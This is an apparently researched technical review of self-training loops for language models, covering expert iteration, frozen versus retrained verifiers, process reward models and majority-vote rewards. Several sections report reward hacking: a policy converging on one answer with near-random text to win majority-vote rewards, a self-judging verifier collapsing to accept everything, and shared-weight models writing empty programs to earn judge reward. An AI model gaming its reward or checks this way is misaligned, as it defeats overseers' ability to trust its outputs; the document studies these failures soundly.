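| 5 | 2,894 | 5,829 | 8,723 |

By round 5, more than a third of the original problems had left the set, and the search had found a solution to a third of the rest. The selection is noisy, because four samples give a poor estimate of the true success rate. A problem that the policy solves one time in ten has a 34 per cent chance of permanently leaving the set at each test.

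Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.70 to 62.95 per cent after 330 GPU-hours. Continuing with DAPO reached 62.02 per cent after 1,883 GPU-hours. DAPO already skips prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, so skipping them was not enough to get past the plateau.

The gain comes from the whole method, which Wu and colleagues built in stages by changing how the search chose its next step and how it assigned credit. The first version scored 60.27 per cent, lower than the policy it started from. They kept the 25 per cent threshold fixed for simplicity, so comparing the stages doesn't show how much the choice of problems contributed.

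### Restarting a prover at each plateau

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies expert iteration to formal proof. Its system, BFS-Prover-V2, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step. The policy proposes one tactic (a command such as applying a known theorem or splitting the goal into cases) at a time, and a tree search explores the alternatives. Each round of expert iteration runs about ten million searches over about three million statements. Each successful proof supplies one training example per tactic.

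Training on all of these tactics soon stopped helping, so the loop selects among them by their probability under the current policy. It drops the most probable tactics, which are mostly obvious steps, and the least probable ones. In the cases that Xin and colleagues examined, the least probable tactics were often needlessly complicated, such as a powerful general-purpose tactic with many superfluous arguments on a simple problem. The policy trains on the tactics in between. Lean's rules stay the same, but the selection changes with the policy from round to round. New ideas are also improbable at first, so the loop may discard some of the tactics that would teach the policy most.

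Performance still levelled off after a number of rounds. Xin and colleagues think that the policy settles into habitual styles of proof and loses the ability to find others. At each plateau, their loop therefore does the following:

1. The best policy so far solves all the earlier problems again and often finds shorter, more direct proofs.
2. The loop selects tactics from these proofs much more strictly than usual.
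3. The selected tactics replace all the earlier training data, and a general pretrained model trains on them from scratch.

The new policy scores lower than the old one at first but overtakes it in later rounds. This loop keeps its latest weights until progress stops, whereas ReST-EM restarts from its base model every round.

On miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter version proved 82.4 per cent of the theorems, compared with 73.0 per cent for its predecessor. A 32-billion-parameter version proved 86.1 per cent, or 95.1 per cent with a separate model to plan the proofs. The 7-billion-parameter version's 9.4-point gain over the predecessor combines the effects of the tactic filter, the restarts and new training problems. The effect of a restart appears only as a jump in the curve of scores by round, which doesn't show what the old policy would have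 achieved with the same extra computation.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key accepts any solution whose final answer is correct, including lucky guesses. The share of accepted solutions that are guesses depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer in 40 per cent of its samples and guesses in the rest. On yes-or-no questions, half the guesses are right, so guesses make up 43 per cent of the accepted solutions. That share falls to 23 per cent with five options, and to about 1.5 per cent if a guess has a one in 100 chance of being right. Zelikman and colleagues name questions with few possible answers as a limitation of STaR, and describe filtering out the bad reasoning as an open problem.

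A hint gives the policy the answer, so it doesn't need to guess, and even requiring a free-form numerical answer offers little protection against false positives. Singh and colleagues give no figures for the extra false positives they saw with STaR's hints.

In theory, if the model fits its filtered outputs exactly in each round, the share of false positives on any one problem should not grow after the first round, because the answer key accepts any solution with the right answer, sound or not. In practice the share could still grow, because a policy may carry an unsound shortcut from one problem to another where it also gives the right answer.

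The choice of problems can also raise the share of accepted solutions that are unsound. Suppose that 2 per cent of the samples on every problem reach the right answer through unsound reasoning. If the policy solves a problem soundly 78 per cent of the time, one in 40 accepted solutions is unsound. If it solves a problem soundly only 2 per cent of the time, half are. The answer key therefore becomes a less reliable filter when a loop moves to harder problems as the policy improves. The risk is greater if the loop searches until it finds a matching answer and then saves the solution, as *DeepSearch* does, because an unsound solution can return in later rounds. To tell whether the policy itself is getting worse, developers would have to read accepted solutions to the same problems in every round.

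Some evidence suggests that ReST-EM did not make unsound reasoning widespread in its model's solutions. Singh and colleagues trained the largest PaLM 2 model on MATH, gave it the 2023 Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics, and marked its work by hand using the examiners' rubric. It did better than every model they compared it with except GPT-4, while several specialised models with high scores on GSM8K did poorly. But this was one exam taken at the end of training, so it can't show how the share of unsound solutions changed from round to round.

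### Programs that pass weak tests

Stricter tests make false positives easier to count in programming. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests to the problems in two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. A program that passes the original tests but fails the larger set is a false positive of the original tests. Zhoubian and colleagues report scores on both versions before and after their two rounds, and the next table shows the shares calculated from those scores.

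| Policy | HumanEval, before (%) | HumanEval, after (%) | MBPP, before (%) | MBPP, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9 | 6.4 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.4 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.0 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 6.5 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

The share of passing programs that were wrong rose in six of the eight comparisons, but mostly by about one percentage point. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one program changes its figures by about 0.7 points. Two rounds of training against tests therefore had little or no effect on this share.

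These figures can't rule out exploitation of the training tests, because a program tailored to one problem's tested inputs works only on that problem, and the policy had not trained on these benchmark problems. To detect this, the developers would have to hold back some tests for each training problem and run them on the accepted programs in every round. A pass rate that rises on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones would be a sign of overoptimisation.

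### What a proof checker guarantees

Unlike an answer key, a proof checker gives no credit for guessing the right answer. In a miniF2F problem from a 1984 competition, a function f takes a whole number n to n − 3 if n is at least 1,000, and to f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and the task is to find f(84). An answer key accepts any solution that ends in 997. The formal version states the answer, and the policy has to prove that f(84) = 997 follows from the definition. If Lean accepts the proof, the statement is true, no matter how the policy found the proof.

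A proof that Lean accepts may still be a poor example to learn from. BFS-Prover-V2 proved one theorem with a single tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs at once, needed more than 2,000 lines. Lean accepts both, so a loop meant to favor short proofs has to do so outside the checker, as Xin and colleagues do when they have their best policy solve old problems again.

The guarantee also covers only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Xin and colleagues built their training set by having general-purpose language models translate large collections of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, with feedback from the compiler. The compiler checks whether a statement is well formed but not whether the translation is faithful. If a translation assumes that a natural number is less than zero, for example, its assumptions are contradictory and any conclusion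 follows from them. The policy can then prove the theorem without doing the intended mathematics, and Lean will accept the proof in every round until someone corrects the statement.

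## Experiments that compare frozen with retrained verifiers

When a frozen verifier fails, a retrained one might do no better, or its gains might be too small to justify the extra labels. A direct test of whether retraining helps would run the same loop twice, once with a verifier trained only on the first policy's solutions and once with a verifier that keeps training on the latest policy's solutions, with the same number of samples and labels in each run. Wolf and colleagues came close to this in simulation. Each of the experiments on real tasks meets only some of these conditions.

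### Three rounds of 16 samples against one of 48

V-STaR, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, collects training data for a policy and a verifier at the same time. It starts with a policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions or, for programming, with a pretrained model that has three worked examples in its prompt. Each round then has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to every training problem.
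2. An answer key or a test suite labels each solution right or wrong.
3. The right solutions join the policy's training data. All the solutions, with their labels, join the verifier's.
4. A new policy starts from the pretrained model and trains on all the policy data collected so far.

The verifier learns from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. In Beth's cookie problem, three of the four sampled solutions reach 6 and one answers a half. The human-written solution also counts as right, so there are four possible pairs. Because the labels come from the answer key, one of these pairs trains the verifier to prefer a solution that reaches 6 through faulty reasoning, by adding four and two. More recent training data doesn't prevent such false positives if the labels still come from the answer key.

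For a problem x with a right solution y⁺ and a wrong one y⁻, the verifier V minimises

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r(x, y) = β · log(V(y | x) / G(y | x)).

Here G is the policy after fine-tuning on human-written solutions, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far V may move from G. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually trains a policy on people's preferences. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with r as the score. V starts as a copy of G, so both scores start at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making right solutions more probable, relative to G, than wrong ones. Hosseini and colleagues rank new solutions by their probability under V.

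A verifier trained with DPO soon becomes worse at solving problems itself, so the method needs a separate policy. DPO still produced a better verifier than the older method of training it to predict a right-or-wrong label. With the same training data, the older kind of verifier could not make good use of more than four candidates on GSM8K.

The main measure is Best-of-64, the chance that the verifier's favourite among 64 random candidates is right. Hosseini and colleagues estimate it by ranking N = 128 candidates from best to worst, numbered from 0:

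Best-of-k = Σ αᵢ · C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k).

αᵢ is 1 if candidate i is right and 0 otherwise, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In their small example, five of ten candidates are right, and the verifier ranks these first, third, fourth, sixth and eighth. Best-of-4 is then 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a random pick.

V-STaR tested whether collecting solutions over several rounds helps by comparing three rounds of 16 samples per problem with one round of 48 from the starting policy, so both versions had the same number of labelled solutions. The experiments used Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MBPP and also tested on HumanEval and 150 easy problems from MATH. The three-round version did better on all four test sets. The paper's headline gains, 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to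 12 in programming, are over weaker alternatives that lack either a verifier or a policy trained on its own solutions.

The equal budget rules out extra data as an explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier because the three-round version also has a different policy, trained on solutions from its improved predecessors. Hosseini and colleagues report that the gap between the two versions stays steady as the number of candidates grows. A better policy could produce a steady gap even if the two verifiers were equally good.

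In the round-by-round results on MBPP, by contrast, best-of-64 scores rose more between the first and third verifiers than between the first and third policies. But the third verifier was trained on three times as many solutions as the first, so its advantage combines the effects of newer data and more data. Having the three-round and one-round verifiers rank the same candidates would have separated the two effects.

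A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3 per cent, possibly because an improving policy supplies fewer new pairs of right and wrong solutions. With 16 samples, eight right and eight wrong solutions allow 64 pairs, 15 right and one wrong allow 15, and 16 right allow none. Pooling the rounds makes more pairs available, because a right solution from round 4 can be paired with a wrong one from round 1, but the mistakes in those pairs are old.

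### Putting the verifier inside the loop

On MBPP, Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to help choose the policy's training data. The policy wrote 64 programs per problem instead of 16, and the test suite labelled each as passing or failing. The loop kept the eight passing programs that a newly trained verifier scored highest. For the verifier's training, it added no more failing programs than it had kept passing ones, so each problem contributed at most 16 programs.

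Hosseini and colleagues trained a new verifier in every round. After three rounds, the policy solved 46.34 per cent of problems with a single sample, and Best-of-64 accuracy was 53.2 per cent. They saw no substantial gain over leaving the verifier out of the rounds, which also avoids the repeated training.

We can infer little from this about loops that depend on a learned filter, because the tests had already removed nearly everything the verifier could usefully have rejected, leaving it to choose among programs that passed. It might have caught a program that passed weak tests by accident, but it had learned from the same test results, in which such programs were never labelled as wrong. At best, it could favour clearer or more typical programs, and favouring typical ones can reduce variety.

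Hosseini and colleagues compared using a verifier with using none. They did not test a frozen verifier in the same position, which would have shown whether retraining mattered. They also tried no other task or sampling strategy, and left a fuller study to later work.

### Practising on old or current solutions

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the age of the solutions that a verifier learns from. Its method, V1-PairRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to solve programming problems and judge solutions at the same time. For each training problem, the model writes four solutions and makes four judgements. In each judgement, it reads two solutions to the same problem and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

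Tests determine the rewards for both jobs. A solution earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If vᵢ is the judge's score for a solution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, a judgement of two solutions earns

½ · Σ 1[|vᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ 0.2] · (1 − |vᵢ − yᵢ|).

The bracket is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise. Without that condition, the judge could get half the maximum reward by always answering 0.5, and in practice it settled on similar middling scores.

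A second failure came from training one model both to write solutions and to judge them. If the judge trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the model can earn a high reward by writing empty programs, because they are easy to recognise as wrong. Singh, Li and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one correct solution. If the judge had its own weights, the policy would have no incentive to write bad solutions for it, so the problem comes from sharing weights rather than from retraining in general.

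For the ablation, the original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each problem before training began. One version of the judge trained on these solutions while the policy trained as usual, and the other trained on solutions the policy had just written. At test time, each version wrote 16 solutions per problem and used 32 judgements to choose one.

The version with current solutions did better on all three benchmarks (LiveCodeBench v5, LiveCodeBench v6 and CodeContests). Both judges kept training and received labels from the same tests, so neither extra labels nor continued training can easily explain the difference. This is stronger evidence that current solutions help than the V-STaR comparison, where the training data of both models differed.

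The ablation still doesn't show how much better the model became at judging, because the same weights are used for solving and judging, and practice at judging can change how the model solves problems. In a separate comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning used all eight attempts per problem for solving, while V1-PairRL used four for solving and four for judging. V1-PairRL's single solutions were correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on the two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Better solutions may also explain some of the advantage in the ablation.

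Changing how a verifier scores solutions can help without retraining it. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with no further training, scored 16 solutions to one problem separately, it gave 12 the maximum score, although only four were correct. The solution it chose was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the solutions in pairs, it chose a correct one. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, pairwise comparison raised accuracy on CodeContests from 66.1 to 73.3 per cent. If a filter's scores have bunched together at the top, pairwise comparison is an easy alternative to try before collecting new labels.

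### Updating a process reward model from search

*ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) retrains a process reward model in every round, using step labels derived from a tree search and an answer key. The policy proposes next steps, and the reward model directs the search towards promising ones. After the search, a step counts as correct if at least one path through it reaches the correct answer.

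The reward model then learns to predict a value for each partial solution. The value starts at zero, and step k changes it according to

v_k = max(v_{k−1} + w_k, 0), where w_k = (1 − v_{k−1}) · (1 − 2e_k) / (m_k + 1).

e_k is 0 for a right step and 1 for a wrong one, and m_k is the smallest number of further steps needed to reach the right answer. In a three-step solution, two right steps bring the value to 2/3. A right third step raises it to 1. A wrong third step leaves one more step to go, so the value falls by 1/6 to 1/2.

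Every round produces new trees, so the reward model learns from the latest policy's steps without human review. The policy trains on solutions from the same trees, keeping only those that reach the right answer. As in expert iteration on board games, the search can improve along with the policy. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with AlphaLLM, a similar system whose critic models stay fixed throughout training, but they don't compare the two experimentally.

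The first reward model had plenty of room to improve. Zhang and colleagues generated the wrong steps in its science training data with ChatGLM2, a model too weak for the questions, and counted everything it wrote as wrong. The reward model may therefore have learned to spot a weak model's mistakes, which may differ from those of the policy it would later guide. Its estimate was within 0.1 of the target value on 69.3 per cent of held-out examples.

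The table shows accuracy on MATH over two rounds, as percentages. ReST-EM uses the answer key but no reward model.

| Policy | Before training | ReST-MCTS, round 1 | ReST-MCTS, round 2 | ReST-EM, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.8 | 31.4 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 29.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| SciGLM-6B | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

On the mathematics benchmark, only the Llama policy improved in the second round, and the Mistral policy lost 6.7 points despite its updated reward model. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as continuous, which is true of the average over three benchmarks. That average rose by 1.5 to 2.1 points in the second round for each of the three policies. But the other two benchmarks consist of science questions and Chinese exam questions, while the training problems were mostly mathematical.

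After one round, test-time search guided by the reward model did not consistently beat a majority vote on MATH for the same number of generated tokens. After further training, search reached 48.5 per cent and voting reached 42.5. The whole method can therefore improve over rounds, but the reward model's share of the gain is unknown. The training changed both the policy and the reward model, and no version kept the first reward model while the policy continued to train.

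### When retraining makes a verifier too strict

Retraining can also introduce a bias. In an experiment in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a small verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, has to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. It can question one or more larger GPT-4o models, called provers, which may argue for the wrong verdict. Each problem comes with two different programs, one that works and one into which GPT-4o-mini has inserted a subtle bug, typically by changing about seven characters.

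Hammond and Adam-Day trained provers and verifiers through eight rounds of expert iteration. In each round, they fine-tuned the models from scratch on the exchanges collected so far. The data included only exchanges in which the verifier reached the right verdict.

Training under this rule made two kinds of verifier stricter, even though every verdict in the training data was true. Both the verifier that worked alone and the one that judged a debate between two provers had started out rejecting too many programs.

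Suppose a verifier accepts 20 per cent of programs, whether they work or not. From 100 working and 100 faulty programs, the rule keeps 20 correct acceptances and 80 correct rejections. Four-fifths of the verdicts in the training data are therefore rejections, even though half the programs worked. The data also omits the 80 working programs that the verifier wrongly rejected, which would have been most useful for training it. If fine-tuning then favours the more common verdict even slightly, the acceptance rate falls again.

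To counter this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some of the exchanges, and changed this share gradually during training. The drift towards rejecting everything became much smaller, and the verifier that worked alone became much more accurate. The average accuracy of verifiers that talked to provers changed little, rising in some set-ups and falling in others.

The benefit was clearer on the hardest programs. Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and measured the share of programs that the verifier got wrong every time. With true labels mixed in, this share fell in every set-up that involved provers, especially in debate.

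Both training schemes used true labels in every round. The first could use them only to remove mistaken verdicts from the data, while the second could also correct those verdicts. Developers who have paid for labels on a verifier's mistakes should therefore train on the corrected verdicts instead of discarding those examples.

No version of the experiment kept the verifier frozen, so it can't show whether retraining was worthwhile. But it does show why retrained filters need checking for wrongful rejections as well as wrongful acceptances, as the three-class example did for a frozen filter.

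### A frozen verifier that gives feedback

A verifier can help the policy without controlling the training data. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used one to give the policy feedback on its attempts. The policy attempts a problem, and the verifier either accepts the solution or explains what is wrong with it. The policy keeps trying until the verifier accepts or the attempts run out. Reinforcement learning then rewards the policy if its final answer matches the answer key.

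Wu and Raghunathan trained the verifier to produce the feedback that a copy of the same model would give if it could see the reference solution, which makes errors easier to find. The verifier itself doesn't see the reference. They also rewarded it for correct verdicts, then froze it while the policy trained.

The policy, Qwen3-8B, had already plateaued under ordinary reinforcement learning. Continuing that training did not improve it, but training with feedback did. The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on two sets of hard mathematics problems.

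| Training after the plateau | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Feedback from the policy itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Feedback from the frozen trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The policy improved even on its first attempt, before any feedback. In the second row, the verifier is the current policy, so it changes throughout training but is never trained to verify. Results with the frozen verifier were 1.4 points better on first attempts and 3.9 points better after feedback. In this case, training the verifier well once helped more than keeping it current with the policy.

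A test with the policy held fixed suggests the same. Wu and Raghunathan took the policy from the plateau and had either the original Qwen3-8B or the policy itself verify its solutions. The policy was only slightly better at this, and training it as a verifier helped much more.

Freezing the verifier was fairly safe here because the policy gained nothing by fooling it. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the exchange ends and the policy gets no reward. Bad advice from the verifier may waste an attempt, but it can't get a wrong answer rewarded. If the training loop rewarded the policy for acceptance by the same verifier, the policy would have an incentive to fool it.

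Even when the policy was not trained, an untrained verifier's scores rose over successive attempts while accuracy barely changed. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct. Training made the verifier harder to fool at test time, but Wu and Raghunathan did not test the trained verifier as the source of the reward.

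The frozen verifier was also needed for only one stage of training. The paper suggests that a better policy could supply harder attempts for training the next verifier, but no run retrains the verifier on those attempts. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen verifier can be good enough for this job, but not whether retraining it would help.

### How the designs compare

The experiments differ in what decided the policy's training signal and in whether a frozen alternative existed.

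| Experiment | What selected or rewarded the policy's solutions | Alternative to the retrained verifier | Equal sampling budget | New labels during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-STaR, three rounds against one | answer key or tests | verifier trained on the first policy's solutions | yes | yes |
| V-STaR, verifier in the loop | tests, then the verifier | no verifier | no | yes |
| V1-PairRL | tests | judge trained on the original model's solutions | nearly; eight extra solutions per problem written beforehand | yes |
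| ReST-MCTS | answer key, after a search guided by the reward model | none with a frozen reward model | no such comparison | yes |
| *Neural Interactive Proofs* | true labels for the verifier's verdicts | none with a frozen verifier | no such comparison | yes |
| Self-Trained Verification | answer key | no retrained version; the frozen verifier is compared with the policy as its own judge | no such comparison | for the policy's reward only |

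In the two experiments that varied the age of a verifier's training solutions, V-STaR and V1-PairRL, recent solutions worked better. But both experiments measured this benefit at test time, when the verifier chose among finished solutions. None of the six experiments used a learned verifier alone to decide what the policy trained on. *ReST-MCTS* comes nearest, since its reward model influences which solutions the search finds, but it still uses the answer key to reject those with wrong answers.

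This gap has a practical explanation. Retraining a verifier requires labels for new solutions, and a researcher with an answer key for every problem can use it to filter the solutions directly. Developers need to rely on a learned filter alone mainly when labeling every solution is too expensive. They then have to decide how many labels to buy and when, which they can't learn from an experiment in which every solution has a label.

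If the verifier alone filtered the data, its quality would probably matter more than these results suggest, because its mistakes would carry over into later rounds instead of each affecting only one answer. A badly retrained verifier would do more damage for the same reason. The small gain from putting V-STaR's verifier in the loop therefore can't be used to estimate the gain in a loop without tests.

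Researchers could still run the missing comparison on problems with an answer key by keeping the key out of the filtering. Suppose they have 48 labels per problem. In one run, they would use all 48 on the first policy's solutions, train the verifier on them, and then freeze it. In the other, they would use 16 in each of three rounds and retrain the verifier on the pooled data. In both runs, only the verifier would select the policy's training data, and the researchers would use the key to measure how many accepted solutions were correct.

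Researchers should also have both verifiers rank the same solutions from every round. If the retrained verifier is better only on the later policies' solutions, the benefit comes from updating the verifier as the policy changes. If it is better by the same margin on the first policy's solutions, the later samples were better training data, and a more varied set of solutions collected at the start might have worked as well.

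## Experiments in which no outside labels renew the filter

A loop without an answer key can still update its filter every round if the latest policy judges its own solutions. This keeps the filter current, but it may make the same mistakes as the policy. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must find the angle between the lines 2x = 3y = −z and 6x = −y = −4z. The model makes a sign error in the direction of the second line, gets a cosine of about −0.41 (114 degrees), and then answers 120. The correct angle is 90 degrees. When the same model checks this solution, it repeats the sign error, gets the same cosine and rejects the solution because 120 degrees doesn't match it. The rejection is correct, but the model would probably have accepted an answer of 114 degrees.

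### How much a model's own judgement adds

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, the accuracy that a model gains by filtering its own solutions, in seven families of pretrained models. Each model wrote 128 solutions to every test question in GSM8K and MATH and judged each solution once, in one of three ways:

- In multiple choice, the model labels the solution "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability of "Correct" serves as the score.
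- In chain-of-thought judging, it writes out its reasons before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, it compares solutions in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

With nearly all of these methods, the smallest models had no positive gap, although they solved some problems. With chain-of-thought scores, the relative gap rose steadily as pretraining compute increased. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

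The gain from filtering depended on the task as well as the model. On trivia questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models of every size by less than one percentage point. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8 per cent of small sudoku puzzles without filtering, and filtering raised that by 17.0 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing on the puzzles, even though a sudoku solution is easy to check in principle.

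Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's solutions. With the same verifier, the gap was smaller for more capable policies, because their errors were harder to detect. A frozen filter has a similar problem when its policy improves, although the policies in this experiment differed in size rather than in how long they had trained on filtered solutions.

A single judging method doesn't capture all of a model's ability to evaluate its own solutions. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three methods used alone, and 3.7 points when a solution had to pass all three.

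The gap shrank quickly when Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the judge gave chain-of-thought verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. With multiple-choice verdicts, tested on the smallest of these models, it fell almost to zero after one round. The latest policy was the judge in every round, so an outdated filter can't explain these drops.

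They suspect that the policy settled on wrong answers to some questions. Over the rounds, it became more likely to solve a question within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many. If all the sampled solutions to a question give the same wrong answer, even a perfect filter has no correct solution to select.

### Majority voting as the filter

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead of a written judgement. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning updates the policy after every 16 problems, so the votes come from a very recent policy.

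They trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on other competition problems. On MATH and on past papers from AIME, an American competition, the vote worked about as well as the true answers. In the best case, the vote roughly doubled the original model's accuracy.

On DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, about halfway through the first pass over the data. The peak was about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then collapsed, whereas with true answers it kept rising slowly. The policy trained on MATH also collapsed, but only after more than two passes over the data.

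The collapse on DAPO coincided with a sudden jump in agreement among the policy's solutions. When Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs, they found near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Because the reward depended on agreement among solutions, a policy that always gave the same answer earned the maximum reward without solving the problems.

The theory of sharpening treats each problem separately and predicts that the policy will converge on its most common answer to each. In this experiment, training generalised across problems, and one answer spread to problems where it must originally have been very rare.

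#### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

A vote can pick the wrong answer and still give useful rewards. Suppose 10 of 32 solutions agree on a wrong answer, 4 are correct and 18 give various other wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the 10 and wrongly gives nothing to the 4, but it rightly gives nothing to the other 18, so 56 per cent of the rewards are right. If 28 solutions later agree on the wrong answer and the other 4 are also wrong, only those 4 get the right reward, which is 12.5 per cent of the total.

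Pan and colleagues observed this decline in TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a very similar voting method. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the policy, the vote picked the right answer on about 70 per cent of problems throughout, but the share of correct rewards fell from nearly 95 per cent to about 80 per cent as the policy's answers became more alike.

A loop that filters and fine-tunes lacks even the early protection, because it trains only on solutions that match the vote. When the vote is wrong, every solution it accepts for that problem is wrong.

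#### Remedies for the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, when accuracy on a small validation set peaks. That set needs correct answers, so outside information is still needed, but only to choose a checkpoint. The jump in agreement can be detected without labels, but accuracy is already falling by the time it appears.

Another option is to drop problems on which the vote is weak. Pan and colleagues tried this with TTRL, requiring the most common answer to have at least a fifth of the votes. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 35.2 per cent, but a threshold of one tenth brought no gain. Early in training, the votes that passed were more accurate than usual, but this advantage disappeared as the policy grew more consistent. A threshold on agreement can't remove a wrong answer that nearly all the solutions share.

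### A verifier that learns to accept everything

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that judges its own responses to detailed instructions. A stronger model first turns each instruction into a checklist. If the instruction asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the checklist has an item for each requirement. The policy writes a response, judges it item by item, and earns partial credit for the items it judges to be met.

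Dash and colleagues tested the policy, Command R7B, on IFEval, a benchmark in which a simple program can check whether instructions were followed, so the policy's own judgement didn't affect the scores. The model scored 73.9 per cent at the start and 55.1 per cent after 400 steps of training on its own verdicts. They call this always-yes collapse, because the verifier comes to accept almost every item, whatever the response contains.

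They give two causes. A model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response that it finds easiest to write, and those are the responses it has to judge. Sharing weights also opens a second way to raise the reward. If θ stands for the shared weights and r_θ for the score, the average reward changes with θ according to

E[r_θ(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇ r_θ(x, y)].

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already produces, and it vanishes if the verifier has its own weights. Even without the second term, any update to shared weights can make the verifier more lenient. V1-PairRL also shares weights, but its rewards are determined by tests.

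Keeping the verifier frozen was safer here. When Dash and colleagues used the initial policy as a fixed verifier, the trained policy scored 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, unchanged from the start. With a fixed verifier from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-20B, it reached 82.4 per cent in the same number of steps. An updated filter can therefore do worse than its own initial version, although the run that collapsed was longer than these two.

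#### How Soft-SVeRL limits the collapse

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards to the shared model:

1. The verifier judges each checklist item several times, which makes the scores less noisy.
2. The model also trains as a verifier. Some of its examples have known labels, and others are recent responses that it has labelled itself. With eight votes on an item, six or more acceptances give a positive label and three or fewer a negative one. Items with four or five are left out.
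3. A penalty applies to responses that fail at least one item. On those responses, training lowers the probability of acceptance for every item that received at least one favourable vote.

The table gives IFEval scores after 100 steps.

| Version | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| Known labels, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.6 |
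| With self-labelled recent responses added | 76.3 |
| With eight votes instead of three | 77.0 |

The total gain of 3.1 points equals about 17 of the benchmark's 541 prompts. Every trained version in the table uses examples with known labels, so none shows that the method works without outside information. The runs also stop at 100 steps, a quarter of the length of the run in which the collapse appeared, so they can't show whether the safeguards would hold in a run that long.

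### Training the verifier on the vote

CoVerRL tries to train a policy and a verifier together without any true labels. One model does both jobs, and each step of training has five parts:

1. The policy writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label, or pseudo-label.
2. The model judges up to eight of the solutions that give this answer. If it doesn't accept more than half of them, the loop drops the problem.
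3. For the remaining problems, the model trains as a verifier. It earns a reward for accepting the solutions with the most common answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. Both kinds of example appear equally often.
4. Whenever the verifier rejects a solution, the policy writes six revised solutions, which earn a reward if they match the pseudo-label.
5. GRPO updates the shared weights on all three tasks.

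The vote supplies the verifier's labels, and the verifier is meant to catch problems that the vote gets wrong. Pan and colleagues trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on MATH. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75 to 88 per cent, and more than 90 per cent of the rewards stayed correct.

The verifier improved from rejecting about 22 per cent of wrong solutions to rejecting nearly half, while rejecting only about 5 per cent of correct ones throughout. If the vote is right on 70 per cent of problems, a filter with the final error rates raises that to about 82 per cent. The rest of the improvement would have to come from better votes.

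The reported rise in verification accuracy, from 55.8 to 81.2 per cent for the same model on MATH problems, overstates the verifier's improvement because the model's solutions also became more accurate. A verifier that accepted every solution would have gone from 53.5 to 69.0 per cent. The verifier's advantage over that baseline grew from about 2 points to about 12, which is still a clear improvement.

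#### What the ablations show

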